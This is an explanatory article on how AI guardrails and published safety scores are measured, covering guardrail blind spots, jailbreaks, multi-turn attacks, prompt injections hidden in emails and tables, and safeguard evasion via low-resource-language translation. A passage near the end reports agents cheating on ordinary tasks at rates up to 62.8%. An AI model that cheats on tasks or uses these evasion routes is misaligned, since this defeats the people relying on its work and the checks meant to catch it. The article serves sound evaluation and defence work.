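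A guardrail can also do badly on new inputs even if it was not trained on any test items. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) collects 18 datasets of attacks and harmless text. Several contain only attacks, and several contain only harmless text, such as emails from the energy company Enron. A classifier trained on this collection might learn that anything laid out like an Enron email is harmless. It would then do very well on other Enron emails without having learned anything about attacks.

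To measure the effect, Fomin held out each dataset in turn, trained activation probes on the rest, and tested them on the one held out. He scored them by AUC, the chance that a classifier gives a random attack a higher score than a random harmless prompt. On Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 under the usual method, in which training and test items come from the same datasets, and 0.912 when the test dataset was new. This means the probe scored the harmless prompt above the attack in about 9% of pairs instead of 0.4%. For the four models he studied in full, the usual method overstated the AUC by 8 to 16.5 points.

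Fomin also trained a classifier to guess which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 96.6% of the time, so the prompts did contain clues to their source that a guardrail could pick up. The standard technical remedies did not close the gap. Fomin works at Zenity, a security vendor, and most of these results concern probes he trained himself, so the effects may be larger or smaller in commercial products. Still, the experiment shows that Young's result could occur without contamination. Which explanation is correct makes little practical difference to the bank, because the published figure is too optimistic either way, and the bank can only find out by how much if it tests the guardrail on prompts from its own setting.

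### Other people's rules and specialist fields

A guardrail may apply its maker's policy perfectly and still make the wrong decisions for the buyer. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) points out that the same action can break one organisation's rules and comply with another's. For example, one bank may let its assistant email a statement to a customer's accountant, while another may forbid it. Giving the guardrail the buyer's policy doesn't always solve this. *DynaGuard* (2025) reports that Llama Guard adapts poorly to unfamiliar rules on subjects unrelated to toxicity.

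Image filters can fail in the same way. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) trained a filter on one of five policies, ranging from one extreme to the other, then tested it on all five. After ordinary training on the policy at one end of the range, the filter labeled every image safe and scored 0% on the other four. A different training method reduced the problem, but the filters still depended heavily on the policy they were trained on.

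*GuardSet-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark first called Poly-Guard, provides the broadest evidence on specialist fields. It uses more than 1,000 rules from over 150 policy documents in eight fields, including finance, law and human resources. Language models wrote examples that break each rule, along with harmless examples on the same subjects. Kang and colleagues tested 19 guardrails on these examples, including commercial services that Young left out because their terms of use restrict this kind of testing. The table shows the miss rates of six of the guardrails in four fields, rounded to whole percentages.

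| Guardrail | Finance | Law | Writing code | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian (3B) | 14% | 26% | 45% | 10% |
| WildGuard | 23% | 36% | 50% | 14% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 39% | 34% | 71% | 24% |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 47% | 67% | 63% | 20% |
| OpenAI's newer moderation service | 91% | 95% | 100% | 53% |
| Azure Content Safety | 100% | 100% | 100% | 98% |

Bedrock Guardrails, which AWS says can block up to 88% of harmful content, missed 47% of the harmful finance items. Its F1 score, on a benchmark that is half harmless, implies that it also blocked about 12% of the harmless finance items. The team wrote the harmless items to resemble the harmful ones, so they were harder than most real traffic. The bank might also do better if it configured the service for its own rules, but it has no reason to expect 88% from this evidence.

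The services at the bottom of the table may be working as designed. A request for help with insider trading contains no abuse or violence, so a filter built to detect those will let it through. Kang and colleagues count this as a failure because they score every guardrail against rules from the relevant field. That standard is right for a bank choosing a filter for financial crime, but unfair for judging whether Microsoft's filter does what it was designed to do.

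Results also vary a lot within a field. On rules for Instagram, the guardrails' average F1 was 0.715 for hate speech and 0.273 for misrepresenting one's identity. A bank worried about impersonation would learn little from an overall score for social media.

Some apparently good results come from guardrails that block almost everything. Llama Guard 2 caught 86.6% of the harmful legal items, more than any other guardrail, but judging by its F1 score, it also blocked about nine in ten of the harmless ones. Kang and colleagues and Young both report that small guardrails sometimes beat larger ones, and Llama Guard 3 is an example in both studies. But in GuardSet-X, about half of the items flagged by the small version of Llama Guard 3 were harmless. Half of the benchmark is harmless, so its flags were about as accurate as random guessing. It beat the larger version on average F1 because it flagged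 more items, which is weak evidence that small models make better guardrails.

The benchmark also has limits. Most of its policies come from Western institutions and global platforms, and one of the four institutions behind it is Virtue AI, a guardrail company. Rule-breaking examples written by language models may also be more obvious than real customers' requests.

### Other languages

Guardrail makers advertise wide language coverage. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites 17 languages for PolyGuard and 119 for Qwen3Guard, and reports that much of the training data behind such claims is machine-translated English safety data. A guardrail trained this way may recognise a translated English threat but miss one that a native speaker would make.

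*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models as guardrails in English and seven Southeast Asian languages, using 21,640 samples that native speakers wrote or checked. It scored each model from 0 to 100 on how well the model ranked harmful items above harmless ones across all thresholds. Scores were on average 5.4 to 6.1 points lower in the local languages than in English, depending on the type of content. Tamil and Burmese were the hardest. Some guardrails' scores dropped much more than others. On general prompts, Llama Guard 4 fell from 92.6 to 84.6, while GPT-4o, a general model instructed to act as a guardrail, fell only from 94.9 to 92.3.

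Local subject matter may be a bigger problem than language, because a guardrail can hardly enforce a taboo it was never exposed to, in any language. On requests to write content that breaks local taboos, GPT-4o scored 65.2 even in English. That score isn't strictly comparable with 94.9, because this kind of score falls when a smaller share of the test is harmful. Annotators also disagreed more about the right answers. For example, some considered criticism of Thailand's royal family safe and others did not.

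Performance seems to drop most in small guardrails. *Unlocking LLM Safeguards for Low-Resource Languages via Reasoning and Alignment* (2025) includes results on 100 simple harmful prompts. The reported scores imply that the smallest Llama Guard 3 caught 98 of these in English but only 61 in Bengali, while the eight-billion-parameter version caught 98 and 91. A buyer who picked the smaller version to save money, after testing it only in English, would not see how much worse it does in Bengali.

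Local training data helps, though part of the improvement can come from a lower threshold for blocking. *SEA-Guard* (2026) describes a guardrail built for Southeast Asia. On replies about culturally sensitive subjects, its eight-billion-parameter version had an average F1 of 51.3 out of 100, against 31.4 for Qwen3Guard of the same size. But it blocked 7.9% of harmless replies, compared with 1.7% for Qwen3Guard, and the two were almost equal at ranking harmful replies above harmless ones (72.3 and 71.4). Qwen3Guard might have closed much of the F1 gap with a lower threshold.

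The models that guardrails protect appear to have improved faster than the guardrails have. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites 2023 work in which translating unsafe prompts into low-resource languages (those with little training data) raised their success rate against one model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) ran a similar test on 13 models released in 2025 and 2026. For frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the gap between high-resource and low-resource languages was at most one percentage point. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026), which despite its title concerns models' own refusals, found that 22 of 61 model configurations were more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) still found non-English safeguards slightly weaker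 than English ones, by an amount that depended on the type of harm.

Wang and colleagues tested add-on guardrails on 315 harmful Bengali prompts. Meta's Prompt Guard let all of them through, and the original Llama Guard let through 95%. Llama 3 8B, with no guardrail, gave a fully harmful answer to only 4.4% of the same prompts. It may have refused the rest, or its Bengali may have been too poor for its answers to be useful. A bank with Bengali-speaking customers may currently get more protection from its choice of model than from its guardrail.

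### Different attacks and longer conversations

Wang and colleagues compared nine guardrails, some of them in two versions, on detection, efficiency and usability. They put the guardrails in front of Llama 3 8B, attacked the guarded model in nine ways, and measured the added delay, the added memory use and the false alarm rate. They counted an attack as a success only if GPT-4o, acting as judge, gave the answer the highest possible score for harm.

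The same guardrail could block nearly all attacks of one kind and miss most attacks of another. Prompt Guard blocked all 1,000 jailbreaks the team sampled from public collections but let through 94% of the prompts from two other attack methods. Guardrails meant for jailbreaks also let through between 51% and 91% of the 203 prompt injections, depending on the guardrail. A single detection rate for "attacks" therefore depends mostly on which attacks the tester chose.

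No guardrail was best at everything. GuardReasoner, a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, had the lowest average rate of successful attacks when it checked prompts, but it was among the slowest and used the most memory. Most of the others added no more than about half a second of delay. One version of SelfDefend blocked 22% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. Wang and colleagues combined their measures into a ranking, and Prompt Guard came first even though it let through 60% of attack prompts on average. It is fast and uses little memory, and the ranking gives delay and memory as much weight as the two measures of security. A bank that cares more about preventing theft than about computing costs would give security more weight.

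Longer conversations can help or hurt a guardrail. Kang and colleagues compared whole conversations with single requests in two fields, and most guardrails did better on the whole conversations, by more than 5% on average. More context gives a guardrail more evidence of what the user wants, which also helps reduce false alarms. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, WildGuard wrongly blocked over 10% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding prompts when it read only the prompt, and under 5% when it also read the reply.

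An attacker can use the extra turns in a longer conversation to adapt. An automated attacker that adjusted its approach over several turns succeeded against Llama 3 8B 91% of the time without a guardrail, and more than 90% of the time with most of the guardrails, including the three that read both the user's messages and the model's replies. GradientCuff, which examines how the model's tendency to refuse shifts as the prompt changes, lowered the rate to 64%. The conversations in GuardSet-X don't change in response to the guardrail, so a good result on them doesn't predict how well it will stop an attacker who keeps trying.

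### Agents and permitted actions

An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps. Suppose the bank's assistant opens Mrs Patel's statement and then emails a summary of her spending to her estranged husband. The assistant is allowed to open statements and send emails, and the email contains nothing abusive or dangerous for a text filter to flag. The harm depends on whose data the assistant opened in one step and who received it in another, and a filter that checks one message at a time never receives both pieces of information.

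Researchers describe many failures of this kind in agents. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) notes that safety can depend on how requests, tool results and actions relate over a whole interaction. The failures listed in *UniGuard* (2026) include acting without adequate approval and trusting a tool's results too readily, which may not be visible in the user's original request. To catch these failures, a guardrail has to see the full record of steps before the agent takes its next action, because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

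In *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, Mozilla.ai, an AI company set up by Mozilla, tested existing open guardrails on two of these problems. It first tested ten detectors on prompt injections hidden in emails and tables. The table covers five of these detectors, and its last column is calculated from the published precision and recall and the number of items in each set.

| Detector | Injections caught in emails | Injections caught in tables | Harmless prompts flagged (approx.) |
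|---|---|---|---|
| Deepset | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 96% | 94% | 26% |
| Sentinel | 82% | 2% | 7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 58% | 4% | 25% |
| Harm Guard | 46% | 9% | 1% |

Sentinel had the best F1 of all ten detectors on emails but caught almost nothing in tables. If the bank had tested Sentinel only on emails and then let the assistant read spreadsheets, it would have had almost no protection there, and the test results would not have revealed the problem.

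The last column casts doubt on Mozilla.ai's conclusion that PIGuard performed "admirably" and was permissive enough to let harmless prompts through. PIGuard's precision was as high as 0.79 on emails and 0.88 on tables only because attacks made up half of the email test and two-thirds of the table test. If one in 1,000 of the bank's incoming documents contained an injection, about one PIGuard alert in 270 would be real. The true figure could be better or worse, because the harmless items in this test were chat prompts from another dataset, and nobody measured how often PIGuard flags an ordinary email.

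Faulty tool calls were even harder to detect. Mozilla.ai gave two adjustable LLM judges, GLIDER and FlowJudge, 13,054 records of an agent choosing a tool and asked whether each call was sound. GLIDER's F1 was 0.38 and FlowJudge's was 0.09. After Mozilla.ai added three worked examples to FlowJudge's instructions, its F1 rose to 0.5 in each of three runs, but its verdicts on the same calls differed between runs. Agreement between runs was about 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The bank would see a stable average on its dashboard even if the same payment request passed one day and failed the next.

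Mozilla.ai points out that neither judge was designed for this job, and *ToolSafe* (2026) says that guardrails made for content moderation struggle with tool calls. Guardrails built for tool calls look more promising. Zheng, Li and colleagues (*StepGuard*, 2026) trained one on pairs of records with the same context but a safe action in one and an unsafe action in the other, which should make it harder for the guardrail to pass by recognising the source of the data. It checks each action before the agent carries it out. On two agent benchmarks, it cut the average success rate of attacks by 77.3%, while the agents' score for useful work fell by 2.8 points. These are the developers' own results, and a bank's tools will differ from those in the benchmarks.

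A fixed rule, like the one that holds large payments to new payees, may be enough to protect Mrs Patel's statement. It would block account data from being sent to any address that doesn't belong to the account holder. The rule covers only the one case someone thought of, but it will work just as well on emails no one has tested.

### What guardrails still stop

A guardrail that does worse on new inputs can still prevent a lot of harm. In tests by Wang and colleagues, an average of 23.7% of attacks on Llama 3 8B succeeded with no guardrail, and 13.5% succeeded with the best one. Most of the attacks that still succeeded came from an attacker that adapts over several turns. For the other eight kinds of attack, the average success rate fell from about 15% to under 4%. Many people who misuse a bank's chatbot will probably paste in something they found online. A filter that stops three-quarters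 of the attacks that would otherwise succeed may be worth having against them, even though this one was among the slowest in the comparison.

Some guardrails, however, hardly helped. The original Llama Guard, checking prompts, reduced the average attack success rate by only one percentage point, to 22.7%. SmoothLLM, which makes small random changes to the prompt, raised it to 30.3%. A guardrail adds protection only when it catches attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, and one with a high detection rate may mostly catch requests that the model would have refused anyway. To find out what a guardrail adds, buyers have to run the same attacks on their own system with the guardrail on and off.

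Developers can also successfully repair a guardrail without retraining the model behind it. Kang and colleagues found that the average F1 on Instagram's rules rose from 0.294 in the first version of Llama Guard to 0.605 in the fourth. F1 on misinformation, which the first version almost entirely missed, rose from 0.045 to 0.692. But F1 on hate speech fell from 0.777 in the third version to 0.734 in the fourth. A bank that installs an update to fix one weakness should therefore rerun all of its tests, including those the old version passed.

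## How a published safety score is produced

To give a model a safety score, someone has to choose which harms to test for, write or collect prompts about them, fix the model's version and settings, run the prompts, judge the responses, average the verdicts and turn the average into a score or grade. Each of these choices can change the result even if the model stays the same. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) divides the process into three stages and describes common problems in each. The makers of HELM Safety, AILuminate and the Artificial Analysis Safety Index followed the same steps but made different choices at most of them.

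### Choosing the harms

Kaiyom and colleagues based HELM Safety on developers' acceptable use policies, the rules about what customers may not do with a model. They chose violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception as the risks to cover. An MLCommons working group chose AILuminate's 12 hazards by consensus. Artificial Analysis used a list of risks that NVIDIA and Microsoft drew up, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* (2026).

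From that list, Artificial Analysis kept only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, including offensive hacking, self-harm, child abuse and weapons of mass destruction. It left out bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends on context. This selection makes the score easier to defend, but the index therefore doesn't test for the bank's most expensive failure, revealing one customer's details to another. Of the three scores, only AILuminate has a category for privacy.

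Companies that make models influenced all three lists through their policies, staff or partnerships. These companies know a lot about how models go wrong, but a bank may worry about different risks.

### Writing or collecting the prompts

Kaiyom and colleagues reused five published benchmarks. The smallest, SimpleSafetyTests, has 100 plainly harmful requests. The largest, BBQ, has 58,492 multiple-choice questions about social bias. The other three are XSTest, HarmBench and AnthropicRedTeam, which has 38,961 attacks that people wrote, some with a model's help. Because the prompts are public, anyone can check the work, but developers may also have trained their models on them.

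Ghosh and colleagues report that MLCommons considered more than 25 organisations to write new prompts, interviewed six and paid three, which each wrote about a third. Fifteen volunteers then checked 30 to 50 prompts each for realism, at most 750 in total across four languages. According to MLCommons' *Technical Users*, each language has 12,000 public practice prompts as well as the confidential ones in the official test. MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard* explains that hiding the official prompts helps prevent developers from fitting their systems to the test. Developers can still train on the practice prompts, though, which may improve their grades more than it improves the answers customers get.

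Artificial Analysis adapted four public evaluations and added one of its own, which tests whether refusals hold up against common adversarial techniques. One of the four is *FORTRESS* (2025), which has 500 expert-written prompts on weapons, political violence and crime, including financial crime. Each prompt has a harmless version, so a tester can tell whether a model recognises the harm or refuses anything on the subject. Scale AI, which built the benchmark, wrote more than 1,010 prompts but published only these 500.

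### Fixing the model and its settings

Developers often update their models without changing the name customers know. In their launch table, Kaiyom and colleagues listed three dated versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo separately and marked some results for other models as outdated because they came from a previous version.

A score also depends on how testers present the requests. The original HarmBench evaluation applied 16 attack methods to each harmful request, and Kaiyom and colleagues describe the benchmark as a measure of how well jailbreaks work. But Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* reports that the HELM Safety leaderboard makes the requests directly and uses a different judge. A model could therefore have two very different HarmBench scores, both correct, and a buyer would be wrong to treat the HELM score as evidence that the model resists jailbreaks.

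Testers also have to decide whether to include guardrails. According to OECD's *AILuminate benchmark v1.0*, the benchmark can be applied to a bare model or to a system with filters around it. In its launch article, Artificial Analysis separates refusals by a proprietary model from refusals by the developer's API (the interface that outside software uses to reach the model). An API refusal may come from a filter that stops the request before the model answers. This filter protects the bank as long as it uses that API, but may be missing if the bank gets the same model from another cloud provider.

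Even with all of this held constant, a model may refuse a request once and answer it the next time. Most services choose each word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. A tester who runs each prompt once gets one of many possible responses.

### Judging the responses

All three scores rely on automatic judges, because having people read every response would be slow and, as Ghosh and colleagues point out, hard to repeat consistently. To build AILuminate's judge, MLCommons had three people label each response in a sample as violating the rules or not, and took the majority view. It used these labels to train several language models, then combined their verdicts with those of other models, partly so that no single developer's judge could bias the score towards that developer's products. MLCommons keeps the exact combination secret because a developer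 could otherwise use the judge as a guardrail, block everything it flags and get a perfect score for a system that isn't perfectly safe.

HELM Safety uses two judges, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which rate each response on a five-point scale. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) found that the leaderboard was still using the May 2024 version of GPT-4o in June 2026. Keeping an old judge makes new results comparable with old ones, but it also means a fairly weak model is rating responses from much stronger ones.

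The FORTRESS team wrote between four and seven yes-or-no questions for each prompt. These make the judge's task more specific, so it can score a reply that reveals two of five dangerous details differently from one that reveals all five. But more structure doesn't always make a judge more accurate. RAND compared several ways of grading with language models and found that a single rubric consistently reduced error the most, while splitting the task into separate criteria did worse.

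### From verdicts to a score

HELM Safety averages the two judges' marks for each response, averages the responses within each benchmark, and reports the mean of the five benchmark scores. If one judge gives a response full marks and the other marks it one step lower, the response gets 0.875 out of 1. Stewart and colleagues counted the same response as a failure because their statistical audit needed a pass or fail. A HELM score of 0.95 could come from a few terrible responses or many slightly flawed ones, so it doesn't mean that 5% of the responses were unsafe.

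Averaging also gives each hazard a weight that perhaps nobody chose deliberately. In the HarmBench data that Stewart and colleagues analysed, 100 of the 398 items ask for copyrighted text and 56 concern chemical or biological harm. Copyright therefore affects the HarmBench score almost twice as much as chemical and biological harm. MLCommons spread its prompts evenly over the hazards, which gives defamation the same weight as weapons of mass destruction.

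Artificial Analysis has to combine two rates, the share of harmful requests a model refuses and the share of harmless requests it answers, because a model that refused everything would come first on refusals alone. If refusals counted double in the weighted mean, a model that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 95% of harmless ones would score 91.7, and so would a model that refused 99% and answered 77%. The first would be a better choice for a bank's own analysts and the second for a public chatbot that teenagers use, so a buyer needs to see both rates.

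AILuminate's grades depend on how other models do. MLCommons divides the system's rate of violations by the rate of a reference system:

relative rate = system's violation rate ÷ reference's violation rate

MLCommons takes the two best-scoring open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and uses the worse of their results as the reference. A model earns Very Good if its violation rate relative to that reference is 0.5 or less, Good if it is between 0.5 and 1.5, Fair if it is from 1.5 up to 3, and Poor if it is 3 or more. Excellent requires a violation rate of no more than 0.1%, regardless of the reference. "Good" therefore means about as safe, on this test, as a small model anyone can download. MLCommons describes it as a "competitive level of safety".

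The reference will change as small models improve. If its violation rate fell from 2% to 1%, a system that stayed at 2% would drop from Good to Fair, so a grade means little without its date and benchmark version.

### When the judge is wrong

Suppose a judge catches 80% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 2% of safe ones. Model A gives 50 unsafe responses to 10,000 prompts, a true failure rate of 0.5%. The judge flags 40 of them, plus 199 of the 9,950 safe responses, so the reported rate is about 2.4%. Model B gives 100 unsafe responses to the same prompts, a true rate of 1.0%. The judge flags 80 of them, plus 198 of the 9,900 safe responses, so the reported rate is about 2.8%. B fails twice as often as A, but its reported rate is only about a sixth higher.

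The general formula, where p is the true rate of unsafe responses, c is the share of unsafe responses the judge catches and w is the share of safe responses it wrongly flags, is:

reported rate = c × p + w × (1 − p)

As with guardrails, most of what the judge flags is safe because unsafe responses are rare. Five out of six of A's reported failures were safe. The false flags also make it harder to tell whether a difference between models is due to chance. With 10,000 prompts per model, a perfect judge would show clearly that A was safer, but with this judge the gap between 2.4% and 2.8% would fall just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

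Ghosh and colleagues consider judge error the largest source of uncertainty in AILuminate's results. Scoring the reference system with the same judge cancels the error if the judge's mistakes multiply every model's rate by the same factor. It helps less if the judge wrongly flags safe responses, because this adds nearly the same amount to every model's rate and makes the models look more alike. The table applies AILuminate's grading rules to five imaginary systems, using the judge described above and a reference whose true rate is 1.0%.

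| True rate | Grade with a perfect judge | Reported rate | Relative rate | Grade with this judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Excellent | 2.0% | 0.72 | Good |
| 0.5% | Very Good | 2.4% | 0.86 | Good |
| 1.0% | Good | 2.8% | 1.00 | Good |
| 2.0% | Fair | 3.6% | 1.28 | Good |
| 4.0% | Poor | 5.1% | 1.84 | Fair |

The judge ranks the systems correctly but gives four of them the same grade, including one that never fails and one that fails twice as often as the reference. AILuminate's real judge may make far fewer mistakes than this one, and the distortion is smaller when models fail much more often than the judge wrongly flags them. But Ghosh and colleagues designed their judge to miss as few violations as possible, accepting more false flags in return, and false flags make it harder for grades to distinguish between systems. They also make the top grade hard to reach, since even a flawless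 system could get Excellent only if the judge wrongly flagged no more than one safe response in 1,000.

### Correcting for the judge

If c and w are known, anyone can work back from the reported rate to the true one. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

true rate = (reported rate − w) ÷ (c − w)

For model A, that is (2.39% − 2%) ÷ (80% − 2%), which gives 0.5%.

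People have to estimate c and w by checking a sample of the judge's verdicts, and small errors in w have large effects on the corrected rate. If they estimate w at 1.8% instead of 2%, the corrected rate for model A rises to about 0.75%. An estimate of 2.2% lowers it to about 0.24%, and an estimate of 2.5% makes it negative, which is impossible. To estimate w to within 0.2 percentage points, they would need to label around 19,000 safe responses. With that much labeling, they could label the test responses by hand and would not need the judge. Estimating c is also difficult, because a random sample of 1,000 of model A's responses would contain only about five unsafe ones.

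The correction also assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for every model. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 2% of A's safe responses but only 1.5% of B's, perhaps because B's style is blander. B's reported rate is then about 2.3%, slightly lower than A's 2.4%, so B appears safer even though it fails twice as often. Correcting both rates with the same value of w would leave the models in the wrong order. Checkers would need to measure the judge's errors separately for each model, and again whenever the prompts changed, since a judge that is accurate on questions about weapons may make many errors on questions about pensions.

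Correcting for the judge's errors makes the overall rate more accurate, but even a perfect correction wouldn't identify which responses the judge got wrong. A bank that wants to know what the failures were like still has to read the responses.

### How many tests, and of what

A score can also be wrong because the test was small. If a model fails two of the 100 prompts in SimpleSafetyTests, its true failure rate on prompts of that kind could be anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

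If the model passes all 100 tests, the upper limit on its true failure rate is about 3%, or three divided by the number of tests. A model with a true failure rate of p has a (1 − p)^n chance of passing n independent tests in a row. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so passing all n tests rules out failure rates above about 3/n with 95% confidence.

Using 3 divided by the number of tests as the upper limit on the failure rate assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose a developer writes 72 scenarios, runs each ten times, and finds no failures in 720 runs. If every run were an independent test, the upper limit would be 3/720, or about 0.4%. But a model that behaves well in a scenario once will probably behave well in it again. If repeating a scenario adds no new information, the developer has only 72 tests, and the limit is 3/72, or about 4%.

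The truth is usually somewhere between. Statisticians measure how alike repeated runs are with a correlation, r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always come out the same. With k runs per scenario, the equivalent number of independent tests is roughly:

total runs ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If r were 0.5, the 720 runs would be equivalent to about 131 independent tests, and the upper limit would be about 2.3%. But a test with no failures provides no information about r, because every run has the same result. Without other evidence about r, the cautious upper limit is 4%. Running each scenario 100 times instead of ten would not reduce that limit, because it would only show more precisely how the model behaves in those 72 scenarios, and the bank wants to know how it behaves in others.

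A low average failure rate can conceal a high rate in one scenario. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a set of public test results from the AI security company Gray Swan, measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives the results as 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Astra's 0.8% could mean that it cheats in one run in 125 whatever the task, or that it cheats in a fifth of the runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, a buyer whose work resembles that one scenario could expect cheating far more often than the average suggests.

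A single scenario could also account for the whole gap between Astra and Fable, if Fable cheated in about five-sixths of its runs there and matched Astra in the others. With a different set of 25 scenarios, their ranking might reverse. A single scenario could not explain Gemini's result, because Gemini must have done worse than Astra in at least 16 of the 25.

A reported 0% is therefore good evidence that a failure isn't common under the conditions of the test. A model that failed in one scenario in ten would have about a one in 2,000 chance of passing all 72. But the result is weak evidence that the model is better than a rival with one failure in 72, and it can't show that the true failure rate is zero. The 4% limit also assumes that the scenarios are a fair sample of the situations the buyer cares about. If all 72 are about weapons, the limit doesn't apply to how often the model will give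 out a customer's address.

If the judge catches only 80% of failures, the upper limit rises from about 4% to about 5%. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of safe responses would raise, on average, about 14 false alarms in 720 runs, so a developer that reports no failures either has a much less sensitive judge or had people review the flagged responses and clear them. Reviewing only the flagged responses removes the false alarms but doesn't find the failures the judge missed, so the published figure can be zero even when the model failed in some runs.

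## What a safety score measures

Even with a perfect judge and thousands of prompts, a safety score only measures how a model did on those prompts. Buyers usually infer more from it, for example that a high-scoring model will reliably refuse dangerous requests. Two audits from 2026 checked inferences of this kind. Stewart and colleagues examined HELM Safety. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (a different team from the one that compared guardrails) examined four benchmarks for agents.

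### Tests that nearly every model passes

Four of HELM Safety's five benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests: SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam, HarmBench and the unsafe half of XSTest. Stewart and colleagues found that all but HarmBench are saturated, meaning nearly every model passes nearly every item. Across the 81 models with complete results, they found average pass rates between 92% and 94% on the three saturated benchmarks. HELM's averages on these items must be at least as high, because HELM gives partial credit for some responses that they counted as failures.

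A bank would have the same problem if it tested applicants for an analyst's job on their times tables. Almost everyone would get full marks, and the few mistakes would mostly be slips. On a test as short as SimpleSafetyTests, chance could easily explain such small differences in scores.

Saturated tests can still identify an unusually weak model, so they are useful as a minimum standard, but they make the overall average less informative. If two models both score 0.98 on four of the five HELM benchmarks, and one scores 0.95 on the fifth, HarmBench, while the other scores 0.75, their overall scores are 0.97 and 0.93. These look almost the same, even though the second model fails on HarmBench five times as often. The newest dated model in the audit is GPT-5.1, from November 2025, so the problem has probably grown since then.

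### Whether HarmBench measures one thing

HarmBench still separates models, with an average pass rate of 67%. A higher score may or may not reflect more of a single attribute, the tendency to refuse harmful requests.

The HarmBench data that Stewart and colleagues analysed contain three types of item: 199 direct requests for something harmful, 99 that place the request in a longer scenario, and 100 that ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text. Suppose model A passes every copyright item and 218 of the other 298, while model B passes only 20 copyright items and all of the others. Both pass 318 of 398 items and score 80%. But A complied with 80 requests involving crime, weapons, harassment and similar harms, while B failed only by reproducing books and song lyrics, so most banks would much rather have B.

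Real models are less extreme than this, and differences between them could have an innocent explanation. Perhaps the copyright items are simply harder, so that models with a weak tendency to refuse fail those first. Item response theory, a method that exam designers use, can separate the two possibilities. In its usual form, it gives each model one number, θ, for how much of the attribute it has, and each item two numbers, b for its difficulty and a for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones:

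chance of passing = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (θ − b)))

On an item of average difficulty (b = 0) with a = 1, a model with θ = 1 has a 73% chance of passing and a model with θ = −1 has a 27% chance. If a is 3, the chances are 95% and 5%. Items can vary in difficulty and sharpness, but a model with a higher θ should be more likely to pass every item. One θ per model could not describe A and B, because A is better on copyright and B is better on everything else.

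The team compared versions of this formula with one attribute and versions with several. They hid a random fifth of the roughly 32,000 results, fitted each version to the rest, and used it to predict the hidden ones. They repeated this for five random splits. They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the version gave to the result that occurred. Lower scores are better, and predicting 50% every time gives 0.693. In the table, the first row and the last column are calculated from the published figures.

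| Version | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual result |
|---|---|---|
| Predict a 67% chance of passing every time | 0.63 | 53% |
| One attribute, items differ in difficulty and sharpness | 0.470 | 63% |
| One attribute, items differ only in difficulty | 0.330 | 72% |
| One attribute, items differ in difficulty, sharpness and minimum pass rate | 0.322 | 72% |
| Three attributes: direct, in a scenario, copyright | 0.258 | 77% |
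| Seven attributes, one for each type of harm | 0.255 | 77% |

Comparing 0.470 with 0.258 overstates the case against a single attribute. A simpler version, in which items differ only in difficulty, scored 0.330, so the 0.470 probably reflects a poor fit as well as a wrong assumption. The best one-attribute version, at 0.322, is a fairer comparison. The three-attribute version still beat it in all five splits, by between 0.060 and 0.067. The seven-attribute version did about as well as the three-attribute one, so the number of attributes remains uncertain, but one is too few.

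Much of the difference seems to come from copyright. A model that never memorised a novel can't recite it, so it may pass a copyright item without refusing anything. Models' estimated scores on direct requests and on requests in scenarios had a correlation of 0.785, while their copyright scores correlated with the other two at 0.451 and 0.603. When the team removed the copyright items and made new splits, one attribute scored 0.293 and two scored 0.278. Two attributes did better in every split, but by only about a quarter of the earlier margin, though the two comparisons use slightly different formulas. A buyer who ignored the copyright items could therefore treat the rest of HarmBench as roughly a measure of one thing, a milder conclusion than Stewart and colleagues draw.

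### Comparing two developers

If HarmBench measured only a tendency to refuse, two models with the same tendency should be equally likely to pass any given item, whoever built them. Exam boards use this idea to find unfair questions. If a maths question is about cricket, pupils who follow the game may do better on it than equally able pupils who don't, which suggests that the question measures more than maths.

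Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic, the only developers with at least eight models in the data. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated tendency to refuse, then compared the two developers' pass rates on each item within each band. To allow for chance, they simulated 5,000 sets of results in which the developer made no difference and recorded the largest gap on any item in each set. They flagged an item only if its gap in the real data was bigger than 95% of these simulated gaps.

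This flagged 13 of the 398 items. When the team instead matched models on their scores for one type of item at a time, only one flag remained. A second statistical method flagged 17 items before this change and two after it.

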